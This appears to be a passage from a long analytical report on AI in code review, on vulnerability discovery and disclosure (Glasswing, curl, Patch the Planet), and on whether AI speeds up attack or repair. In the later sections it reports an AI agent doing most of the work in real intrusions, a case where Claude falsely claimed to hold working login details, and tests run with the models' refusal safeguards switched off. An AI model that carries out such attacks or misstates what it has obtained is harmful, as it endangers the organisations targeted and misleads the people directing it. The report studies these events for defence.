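| Starts with high or very high trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
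| Approves mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Blocks the change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approves it anyway and records the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Stops reviewing if nobody clearly owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Reviewers said they ran or inspected tests more often for AI-written code than for human-written code, but fewer treated passing tests as enough reason to approve it. That makes sense if the same agent wrote the tests. About a fifth said they checked difficult logic in AI-written code by rewriting part of it themselves, compared with 11% for human-written code.

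For AI-written changes, 36% of respondents also wanted the author to summarise which parts AI had generated, and 34% wanted her to state that she could explain and maintain the code. Both figures were at least twice as high as for human-written changes. Among the respondents who found AI-written changes harder to approve, 41% mentioned missing knowledge of the project and 29% mentioned code that looked right but was wrong. A practitioner in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) also says that plausible violations are harder to catch than obvious ones.

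These standards are sensible, but people may not keep to them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without commenting. The LeadDev survey that Kerner reported, which CodeRabbit sponsored, also suggests that careful reading is less common than manual approval. 82% of respondents said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-written code before merging. But 58% said they understood the intent of such code without understanding every detail, and another 11% mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of the system.

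### What AI reviewers catch

Many tests of AI reviewers have compared their comments with those of human reviewers, which penalises an AI for finding something that the people missed. Yang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, instead built 1,000 tasks around known bugs from the history of open-source projects. In half of the tasks, a human reviewer had spotted the bug before the change was merged, and in the other half someone discovered it later. The AI reviewer saw the original change without being told that it had a bug, and had to rank its findings by severity.

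Claude Opus 5 listed the known bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of tasks, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 about five months earlier. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before the code was merged and 64.2% of those found afterwards. The second figure is more impressive because those bugs had got past whatever review the project did. Anthropic has since released a newer Opus model, so the best score today is probably higher.

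This is strong evidence that an AI reviewer is worth having, but the score ignores false alarms, so a reviewer gets full credit even if four of its five findings are useless. Many of the changes also date from before coding agents existed, which makes the test weaker evidence about bugs in AI-written code. The models may also have been trained on some of these public projects. On 800 further tasks from one company's private code, performance fell by as much as 25.5%, partly because more of those bugs could be found only with knowledge of the wider project.

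AI reviewers did worse on large, varied changes and on bugs that depended on distant parts of the code. They seldom ran the code they were reviewing; Opus 5 did so in fewer than one in ten of its steps. Some also accepted a misleading description of the change, which is a concern when another AI wrote the description. Telling the reviewer to explore the codebase more improved results by up to 5.8% and raised costs by about 10%. Using several agents together improved results by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much.

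The bugs an AI reviewer misses matter most to a company deciding whether it can replace a person, as it does for some changes in Meta's RADAR. If the AI assists people instead, false alarms matter more because someone has to read them. In the LeadDev survey, 74% of respondents said a person always or usually verified what the AI flagged.

In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this noise in GitHub pull requests. Projects merged 45% of the pull requests that only automated reviewers had commented on, and 68% of those that only people had commented on. The researchers then searched the comments on 98 abandoned pull requests for words that indicate an important problem, such as a crash or a security flaw. In 60% of these pull requests, at most about three in ten comments raised such a problem.

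The study can't show that noisy comments caused the abandonment. It measured noise only in abandoned pull requests, so merged ones may have received equally bad comments. Maintainers may also have had little interest in the changes they left to automated reviewers. Also, 36 of the 98 involved GitHub's security scanner, a different kind of tool from a language model that reads the whole change.

A more direct measure is how often developers act on a comment. Chowdhury and colleagues cite an analysis in which developers addressed 60% of human reviewers' comments, but between 0.9% and 19.2% of AI reviewers' comments, depending on the product. An ignored comment can still be correct, and developers may find a colleague harder to ignore than a machine. But if they ignore more than four out of five AI comments, many of the bugs that AI finds may reach users.

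### When the author and the reviewer miss the same things

In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written. The practice is also growing in open source. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 248,641 AI-written pull requests that AI had reviewed. In 208,145 of them, the same product wrote and reviewed the code.

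Suppose the photo company's code contains 100 faults, and two reviewers each miss 20. If their errors are independent, the second reviewer catches 80% of the faults the first one missed, so only 4 get past both. If they miss exactly the same faults, all 20 get through and the second review catches nothing new.

Faults in log files show how this could happen. Suppose the photo company's login page records each failed attempt in a log, along with the name the visitor typed. An attacker types a name that contains a line break, followed by text that looks like a genuine log entry. Anyone who later investigates a break-in will see a record of an event that never happened. The program should remove line breaks before recording the name, but nearly every model in Santos de Moura and colleagues' study wrote code that left them in, regardless of the model's maker or release date. If an AI reviewer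 has the same blind spot, it will approve the code.

Wu and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much models' errors overlap. Claude Fable 5 failed to write working, secure code in 337 of the 450 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 339. The table compares the number of shared failures with the number expected if the models' errors were independent.

| Models | Tasks all of them would fail if errors were independent | Tasks all of them failed |
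|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | About 254 | 288 |
| All six models | About 107 | 252 |

The overlap arises partly because some tasks are hard for any programmer, and perhaps also because the models learned from much of the same public code. Either way, adding models helps less than simple multiplication would suggest. It still helps, since at least one of the six succeeded in 198 tasks, compared with 113 for the best model alone.

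These are errors in writing code, and a model may recognise a mistake in review that it would have made as an author. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb say they can't tell from their data whether this happens, because the records don't show which faults the code contained. They found no obvious sign that products review their own code more leniently. Three of the four products they compared wrote 58% to 65% more comments, on average, on their own pull requests, although a few heavily criticised changes account for most of the difference.

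Buying an AI reviewer from a different company doesn't guarantee independence either, because two products may run on the same model. To measure the overlap properly, researchers would have to plant known faults in realistic code changes and compare reviewers that use the same model as the code's author, a related model and an unrelated one.

People and AI appear to make somewhat different mistakes. In Yang and colleagues' test, Opus 5 missed 20.4% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 35.8% of those found after merging. If those rates apply to the photo company, and its human reviewers miss 20 faults in 100, the AI would miss about 7 of those 20. It would miss about 5 if its errors were independent of people's, so most of the benefit of a second check remains even with the overlap. The true overlap is probably larger, because a bug that neither people nor AI can see may never have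 been recorded in the project's history.

### What reverts and bug reports leave out

Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports, and He and colleagues found no rise in reverts. Both measures might be expected to rise if reviewers were missing many more faults than before, but some of the most damaging faults would hardly affect either.

Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month. Twenty break something obvious, and the team reverts them within days. Two others contain vulnerabilities, and on average the team finds one in four vulnerabilities in time to revert the change. Now suppose AI doubles the number of vulnerabilities and everything else stays the same.

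| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that break something obvious | 20 | 20 |
| Changes that contain a vulnerability | 2 | 4 |
| Average number of reverts | 20.5 | 21 |
| Revert rate | 2.05% | 2.1% |

The danger has doubled, but no manager would notice the difference in the revert rate.

Other faults take a long time to appear. A billing program that mishandles leap years could pass review today and work correctly until 29 February 2028. By then the team may have built so much on the program that they repair it instead of reverting the original change.

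Correct code can also cause trouble later. An agent asked to shrink photos for a new page might write a third resizing function because it overlooked the two that already exist. Nothing breaks, so nobody reports a bug. If someone later finds that all three mishandle rotated pictures, a developer has to fix the mistake in three places and may know of only one. Among Rahman and colleagues' respondents who found AI-written changes harder to approve, 27% mentioned needless complexity, duplication or upkeep.

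Bug reports also depend on how many people use the software and how hard people look for problems. A company that merges more code but gains no users may receive no more reports, even if the code is worse. When a company starts searching its old code with AI, the number of known vulnerabilities will jump even though the software has not become less safe.

Many companies don't collect even these imperfect figures. In the LeadDev survey, 22% of respondents said their organisations tracked defects that reached users, while 30% tracked how much AI processing they used. Another 24% tracked no measures of code review.

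## Whether flaws found by AI get fixed

Many companies don't track the faults their reviewers miss, but Anthropic publishes detailed counts of the flaws its models find in open-source software. These counts are unusually good evidence of what happens after an AI search. Someone still has to confirm each finding, tell the maintainer, write or check a patch, and release it, which takes much longer than the search.

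### From a suspected flaw to a patch

Anthropic gives selected defenders early use of its strongest models through Project Glasswing. It also scans open-source projects itself and tracks the results on a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). If Claude finds that a malicious file crashes the image library, Anthropic adds the crash to its list of candidates. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, judges whether the bug is real and how serious it is, and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic sends other findings to maintainers without this check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them.

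These were the counts on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | What it means | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Claude suspects a flaw | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | An outside firm has checked it | 6,376 |
| Confirmed | The firm thinks it is real | 6,009 |
| Reported after review | The maintainer has the firm's report | 1,862 |
| Reported directly | The maintainer has a report that no firm checked | 3,225 |
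| Reported in total | The sum of the two rows above | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged | The maintainer has replied | 3,635 |
| Patched | The project has fixed the flaw since the report | 629 |

The firms had reviewed about one candidate in six and confirmed 94.2% of those. Fewer than a third of the confirmed findings had reached a maintainer as a reviewed report, and Anthropic says that it and the firms lack the capacity to report them all. Maintainers had replied to 71% of the reports they received and fixed 12% of the flaws.

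### The dispute over the results

VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, gives a much harsher account. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings and calls this "a staggering failure". It also counts 7,349 findings made public, 1,654 marked as duplicates and 419 withdrawn.

The share of flaws fixed depends heavily on which two numbers one compares:

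| Fixes | Compared with | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 217, from VulnCheck | All 37,966 candidates | 0.6% |
| 217, from VulnCheck | The 7,349 findings "made public" | 3.0% |
| 629, from Anthropic | All 37,966 candidates | 1.7% |
| 629, from Anthropic | The 5,087 findings reported to maintainers | 12.4% |

VulnCheck took its figure of 217 from Anthropic's ledger, a separate list of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Each entry begins as a hash, a code computed from the details of the flaw. The hash doesn't reveal those details, but it lets Anthropic prove later that it already had them. Most of the 7,349 findings "made public" are therefore still secret, and maintainers haven't yet heard about some of them.

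The ledger also seems to be a poor guide to the number of fixes. VulnCheck found only 15 more fixes listed there in November than in September. Over roughly the same period, the total on Anthropic's dashboard rose by 208. It started at 421, the figure Garrity (2026) recorded for VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Garrity suspects that Anthropic compiled the ledger with AI and didn't check it enough. The ledger may also be incomplete because Anthropic withholds most details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends.

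VulnCheck's own research also suggests that 217 is too low. The company searched public records and changes to Linux and found 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic. Some of these may come from work outside this programme. A CVE also doesn't guarantee a fix, but projects usually publish the two together.

The best measure of how maintainers have responded is therefore 12.4%. That is still low, partly because of the delay between report and fix. If Anthropic sent 1,000 reports a month and maintainers fixed every flaw exactly six months later, they would have fixed only 1,000 of 7,000, or 14%, after seven months.

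But delay can't explain all of it. Openwall (2026) quotes the dashboard as of 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of 97 fixes. By November it knew of 629 fixes. Even if all 629 were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those reports still had no known fix more than five months later. Some may have been duplicates, and maintainers may have fixed others without telling Anthropic. But the usual disclosure period is only 90 days, so many projects are clearly not keeping up.

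From September to November, maintainers fixed about 100 of the reported flaws a month. At that rate, they would need three to four years to deal with the 4,458 that had no known fix in November, even if Anthropic sent no more.

Anthropic's defenders can also point to fixes that the dashboard leaves out. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's figures cover only open-source projects, and that Anthropic did much of the scanning itself. Glasswing members publish their own results, such as the 271 Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla found. According to devtake, Anthropic said in May that users of Claude Security, its product for scanning a company's code, had patched 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. That is more than three times the number that open-source maintainers are known to have fixed since the programme began. Outsiders can't check the figure, but it is plausible because a company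 can order its paid staff to fix its own code. Those patches don't help volunteer maintainers get through their unread reports.

VulnCheck's argument about duplicates is weaker, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, and VulnCheck takes the rise as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Garrity has better evidence of this, having found 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them.

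VulnCheck is right that maintainers are overloaded, and the duplicates support this. Anthropic discovered that many findings it had already reported were duplicates, so some maintainers must have received two reports about one bug. VulnCheck is also right that repair is far behind discovery, but its 0.6% figure mostly reflects how few of the candidates anyone has checked and sent to a maintainer.

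### What happened at curl

The two sides also disagree about how many of the findings are worth fixing. Anthropic's 94.2% includes bugs someone had already reported and bugs the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Maintainers also rate the flaws as less severe than Claude does. Among findings both had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way, according to Garrity.

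The experience of curl helps explain the disagreement. curl is a program for transferring data over the internet, and its code runs in an estimated 30 billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written about AI-assisted bug reports since a time when most of them were nonsense.

curl used to pay from $500 for a minor vulnerability to $10,000 for a critical one. Stenberg told LWN that about one report in six had once described a real flaw, but that this fell to one in 20 or 30 as people submitted whatever a chatbot had written. Some AI-assisted work was already good. In Stenberg, in *A new breed of analyzers*, two people using newer tools had sent more than 400 suspected problems, with few obvious false alarms. But the bad reports kept coming, and curl stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026.

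The reports changed in March, when curl returned to HackerOne, a website for submitting vulnerabilities. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) writes that "The slop situation is not a problem anymore." He adds that the number of reports had doubled, but about 15% to 16% now described real vulnerabilities. By autumn, every report showed signs of AI.

Better reports can mean more work. Suppose a project gets 100 reports, of which four describe real vulnerabilities. If it then gets 200 and 15% are real, it has 30 to fix. Willison quoted Stenberg as saying in April that he was spending "hours per day" on reports.

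Anthropic had a similar shortage of reviewers. In October, its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but reviewed only about 6,000. It therefore offered projects OSS Scanner, which sends them findings that no human has reviewed. Maintainers don't have to wait for a security firm, but they must review the findings themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with reports of serious flaws.

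curl signed up, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

VulnCheck had questioned Anthropic's 94.2% figure by citing curl's early verdicts, when the team had decided that 19 of 34 reports did not describe vulnerabilities. In the final results, only 11% of the reports described vulnerabilities, but 91% described something that needed fixing. A reviewer who checks whether bugs are real can therefore give a very different figure from a maintainer who checks whether the same bugs endanger users.

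No firm had checked these reports, unlike the ones behind the 94.2%. Claude had rated 44 of the 45 as low in severity, whereas the firms gave priority to the most serious findings. curl had also recently become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability.

An earlier scan of curl with Mythos Preview produced a similar mixture on a smaller scale. heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* reports that of five findings, one was a minor vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms that curl's documentation already explained. curl is unusually well tested, so scans of less careful projects may turn up more serious flaws.

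Fixing the 41 real problems improved curl, but perhaps not by enough to justify the effort. Stenberg says AI tends to find bugs that no user has encountered, often by combining options in ways nobody would. The reports are repetitive and run to hundreds of lines. If later scans find only equally trivial problems, curl may leave the scheme.

Maintainers have started to protect their time. Since 26 October, the curl project has told people to report minor and medium vulnerabilities in public, and it keeps only the serious ones secret. Anyone can now help judge a report or improve a fix, but attackers can read about the flaw before the fix is released. Stenberg acknowledges this drawback but sees no way to avoid it when the main maintainers are close to their limit.

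The volunteers who issue CVEs for the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects, stopped all security work from 17 September to 6 October. They still published 34 CVEs in September, more than in any previous month. Gascón (2026) reports in *Newsletter #017* that no emergency occurred during the break.

### Filtering the findings first

In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, tried to do more of the work before contacting maintainers. They reduced thousands of AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects.

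According to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, a Microsoft model scanned the code and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out a suggested fix. They spent an average of about two days checking each project. If that is the total staff time, it comes to roughly an hour for each report they sent.

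The projects included ImageMagick, which processes images, and Netty, which handles network connections. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached an official release. An ImageMagick maintainer said that he or she normally spent 30 minutes to an hour reading and understanding a security report before starting a repair, and that these reports made the work much more efficient.

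The pilot's 56% fix rate and Anthropic's 12% come from projects that weren't comparable, as all six in the pilot had received money from a GitHub fund for open-source security. The pilot also had no control group, such as similar projects that received the same reports without suggested fixes.

Microsoft researchers used the same system on Linux and demonstrated eight ways for an ordinary user to take control of a machine (Zhang, 2026, *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*). Trail of Bits, whose engineers check AI findings for OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, publishes the programme's results.

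| Programme | Reports sent | Flaws fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dashboard | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Patch the Planet | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |
| GitHub and Microsoft pilot | 99 | 55 | 56% |
| Microsoft's Linux reports | 59 | 38 | 64% |
| OSS Scanner's reports to curl | 45 | 30 | 67% |

The last row includes ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities, and the programmes ran for different lengths of time. Still, curl fixed the largest share even though nobody had filtered its reports. The number of reports per project doesn't explain the pattern either. Anthropic sent each project about seven on average, while the pilot sent more than 16.

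The maintainers' circumstances probably matter more. curl asked for the reports, and Stenberg works on the project full time. Many of the 680 projects on Anthropic's dashboard may have nobody working on them full time. Filtering would save their maintainers from reading bad reports, but it wouldn't give them time to fix the real flaws.

### Whether AI-written patches help

If maintainers lack time for repairs, AI could write the patches too. The cloud-software foundation CNCF encourages this in *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), where it tells people who find flaws with AI to send a working demonstration and a pull request with a tested fix.

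Demonstrations already seem to help maintainers, who can trigger a bug immediately instead of guessing whether it exists. Stenberg says the reports curl receives now often include a good way to reproduce the problem, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a researcher's work.

Patches have been less reliable. Some of the patches that came with curl's 45 reports were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the long report and write the fix. Zhang, Park and colleagues tested simple agents on the AI Cyber Challenge's flaws, and the agents repaired only about half of them, though newer models would probably do better.

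Few programmes publish how often maintainers accept AI-written security patches, but the Patch the Planet figures come fairly close. Of the 2,036 reports, 466 had a merged fix, 213 had one waiting for a decision, and the other 1,357 had neither. About 69% of those fixes had therefore been merged. That share leaves out any fixes that maintainers rejected, and people may have written or corrected some of the fixes, so it is not a true acceptance rate for AI-written patches. In Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' data, which cover AI-written changes of all kinds, Python projects closed 23% of agents' pull requests without merging them.

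Even an unreliable patch saves a maintainer time on average if checking it takes less time than *p* × *w*, where *p* is the chance that the patch is right and *w* is the time she would need to write her own.

Suppose the maintainer of the image library needs 45 minutes to understand a report, two hours to write a fix and 30 minutes to check someone else's.

| Patch supplied with the report | Average time per flaw |
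|---|---|
| None | 2 hours 45 minutes |
| Right half the time | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Right 90% of the time | 1 hour 27 minutes |
| Always right | 1 hour 15 minutes |

The patches help in every case, but even perfect ones leave her with more than an hour's work. If cheap AI searches also double the number of reports, as happened at curl, she will spend 2 hours 30 minutes with perfect patches for every 2 hours 45 minutes she used to spend without them, so nearly all the saving disappears.

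The table is also accurate only if the maintainer notices every bad patch. Suppose an AI patch for the memory flaw rejects oversized files in the new format but leaves the same mistake in the code for an older format. The malicious file no longer works and every test passes, so she merges the patch. Stenberg says that as soon as curl announces a batch of vulnerabilities, researchers use AI to search the fixes for this kind of omission. These searches can expose an incomplete patch quickly, but they also give the maintainer another report to deal with.

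TNW (2026) reports that a scan Anthropic announced in August requires a person to review and approve every patch. Anthropic also put $35 million of credits into an open-source security fund to pay for patching, automating that work, and designs that rule out whole classes of attack. The designs may be the best use of the money in the long run, because nobody has to confirm or patch a flaw that can't occur. They wouldn't prevent most of curl's vulnerabilities, though, since Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81 that curl had confirmed in 2026.

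AI might also reduce the time people spend confirming reports. The software company Elastic received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes an AI system that assesses each report for about $2 and whose decisions match those of human reviewers 85% of the time.

That figure may overstate how well the system works. In a programme where only 15% of reports are real, as at curl, a system that rejected every report would also agree with people 85% of the time. Elastic's system may do much better than that, but a company deciding whether to rely on such a system needs to know how many real vulnerabilities it rejects. Checking a false alarm may take a maintainer an hour, while wrongly rejecting a report could leave a flaw open to an attacker who has run the same search.

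## Whether attack or repair is speeding up more

A system's exposure window is the time from when attackers can use a flaw until someone installs the patch. AI could shorten the window by speeding up repair or lengthen it by speeding up attacks, so the case for AI-assisted defence depends partly on which effect is larger.

### Why a faster patch may not help

Suppose a researcher reports the memory flaw in the image library on 1 March, and the maintainer releases a patch on 30 March. An attacker studies the patch and has a working exploit three days later. The patch takes six weeks to reach the machines of a hospital that uses a product containing the library, because the supplier has to rebuild the product and the hospital has to test the update.

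| What happens | Patch released | Exploit ready | Patch installed | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything as above | 30 March | 2 April | 11 May | 39 days |
| AI writes the patch sooner | 3 March | 6 March | 14 April | 39 days |
| The hospital installs it within a week | 30 March | 2 April | 6 April | 4 days |

Releasing the patch 27 days sooner doesn't help the hospital, because the attacker learns about the flaw from the patch and also starts 27 days sooner. It would help if the attacker had found the flaw without the patch. If he had an exploit by 10 March, the slow release would leave the hospital exposed for 62 days, and the fast release for 39 days.

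Faster exploits hurt careful organisations most. If AI lets the attacker write the exploit in an hour, the hospital is exposed for 42 days instead of 39. But a bank that installs every patch within two days, and used to finish before the exploit existed, would now be exposed for up to two days.

### The December network test

AI models have become much better at attacking networks in tests. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the full results for three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the hardened simulated network with no planted flaw. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute built the network with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design.

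| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The "five hours" in many headlines was the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's best run. Both successful models formed and tested their own theories about the network and built tools as they went, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests. The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for much longer.

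The test conditions make it hard to predict what would happen on a real network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error let the models start roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold, though without login details. The test is therefore better evidence of how well the models move through a network than of how well they get into one.

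Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team. The median run took 15 hours, which might give a real team time to notice the intruder and cut it off, though the test can't show whether the models would have set off alerts or learned to avoid them. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search.

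Finally, the institute switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse to help with attacks. An ordinary customer would not get the same results, but someone who bypassed the safeguards might.

Even with these limits, the low cost is worrying. At $168 a run, $10,000 pays for about 60 attempts. If a real security team stopped 19 out of every 20, about three would still succeed.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found large gains in a test on real software and hardware. The success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and on hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite", so these models may still be unable to compromise the best-protected systems.

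### Attacks that AI has helped carry out

The best-documented real AI-driven attacks are more than a year old. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have login details that didn't work.

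If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same number of people could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. In the ransomware case Salesforce described, a person did even less, starting the attack and leaving the rest to an AI agent.

More attackers now seem to be working this way. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen such a rise since September. Attackers were using AI agent software designed for authorised security testing. One such tool was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Martin doesn't say how much of the work in these attacks was done by people.

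According to the NCSC, the agents work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run, but they haven't used any new kind of weakness. A typical weakness they exploit is a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The agents are also noisy, so defenders can detect them fairly easily, though the NCSC warns that later tools may be quieter.

These cases show that AI-run attacks are real, but not how common they are. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security firm Rapid7 found signs of AI in 8% of the incidents it tracked from July to September. The true share may be higher, because a victim often can't tell whether a person or an agent typed the commands.

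### More patches, and somewhat more exploited flaws

The number of known flaws has grown much faster than the number that attackers are known to use. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports October figures from Talos, the research group of the network company Cisco. Published vulnerabilities had risen 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of flaws with confirmed attacks had risen 37%. The ratio of exploited to published flaws therefore fell by about a third.

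Microsoft's monthly updates show the difference most clearly. Before June, they covered about 100 vulnerabilities on average. September's update covered 975, including three that attackers had already exploited, and October's covered 1,415, including one already exploited. Talos published the October count on the day of the release, so it excludes any later attacks.

Counts of exploited flaws vary widely by source. For the first half of 2026, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counts 239, compared with 82 on the US government's list. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 495. That is only about 12% more than VulnCheck's 2025 average of 442 per half-year (884 for the full year).

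VulnCheck's figures also show how long after publication it first saw evidence that attackers were using a flaw:

| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By the day of publication | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days later | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| More than a year later | 36.2% | 29.9% |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that the median time to exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, but this overstates how much attackers sped up. Much of the fall came from attackers taking up fewer flaws that had been public for more than a year. The share of flaws exploited by the end of the first month hardly changed, at 38.0% in 2025 and 38.6% in 2026, though more of that exploitation came after publication and less before it.

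Rapid7's figures look far more alarming than VulnCheck's. Townsend reports that attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average, and Pogorelec (2026) gives another figure in the title, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. An average of three days can't include many flaws that had been public for years, so Rapid7 presumably counted mainly recent ones. Its figures are more useful for deciding how quickly a hospital should install a new patch for a serious flaw, and VulnCheck's for seeing which flaws attackers use overall.

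Working exploits are also becoming easier to find, although the increase is smaller than it looks. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, 87% of its total for 2025. That rate is about 40% higher than last year's. But many of the new ones are AI-written fakes or contain no exploit code, and they waste both attackers' and defenders' time.

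### How long installation takes

Much less is known about installation, although it takes up most of the window in the hospital example. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* gives older figures for flaws in devices at the edge of a network, such as the ones that let staff connect from home. Organisations fully fixed only about 54% of these flaws during the year, and the median time to do so was 32 days, which is far too slow if attackers need three.

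The record number of patches doesn't necessarily make this worse. A company can install hundreds of Microsoft's fixes in a single update, so 14 times as many fixes doesn't mean 14 times as much installation work. But the company still has to test the update, and each additional change could break something. Projects that release each fix separately create more work for their users.

Slow patch installation remains a common cause of break-ins. Even hackers linked to governments often use flaws that already have a patch, according to the NCSC's annual report, as reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). AI has clearly sped up the discovery of flaws and the release of patches, but there is no comparable evidence that it has sped up installation.

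### Whether attacks still lag behind patches

Martin observed in September that patching was at a record level while the rate of attacks was much flatter. As of 3 November, experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of vulnerabilities. By then the Linux kernel project alone was patching more than a thousand vulnerabilities a month.

Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, so attackers have responded. But it gave no figure for the rise, and some of those attacks may have replaced ones that people would have carried out by hand. Attacks would need to have risen 14-fold to match the growth in Microsoft's patches.

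The usual counts may also not show the change. The US government's list of exploited flaws counts each flaw once, whether attackers use it against ten organisations or ten thousand. An agent that gets in with a forgotten key adds nothing to the list, because the key is not a flaw in a published program. Attacks could therefore rise sharply while the number of exploited flaws on the list barely changes.

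### When a fix reveals the flaw

Coordinated disclosure keeps a vulnerability secret for a period called an embargo. In open-source projects, the fix can reveal the vulnerability during that period, because it is public and may appear days or weeks before users can install it. Few experts used to have time to search thousands of ordinary changes for the one that mattered, so most fixes went unnoticed until the announcement.

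AI makes that kind of reading easy. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, so embargoes protect users less than they used to. VulnCheck's table fits this argument, because the share of flaws exploited in the month after publication rose from 9% to 15%. But the rise could have other causes, and the table doesn't show how attackers wrote their exploits.

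Some projects make the problem worse by fixing a flaw in the main codebase but forgetting to copy the fix into the released version that people use. Users who install every update on the first day are then still exposed, because the newest release still has the flaw. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, says he has found thousands of these missing fixes, some serious and in popular projects. He says the maintainers usually know that they are fixing a security flaw. But only they know which old versions they still support, copying the fix is often a manual job, and small teams tend to neglect the automation that would do it.

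Madhavapeddy proposes patching and releasing faster. This shortens the time when a fix is visible but nobody can install it, which would help the careful bank. It does little for the hospital, whose six-week delay begins after the release.

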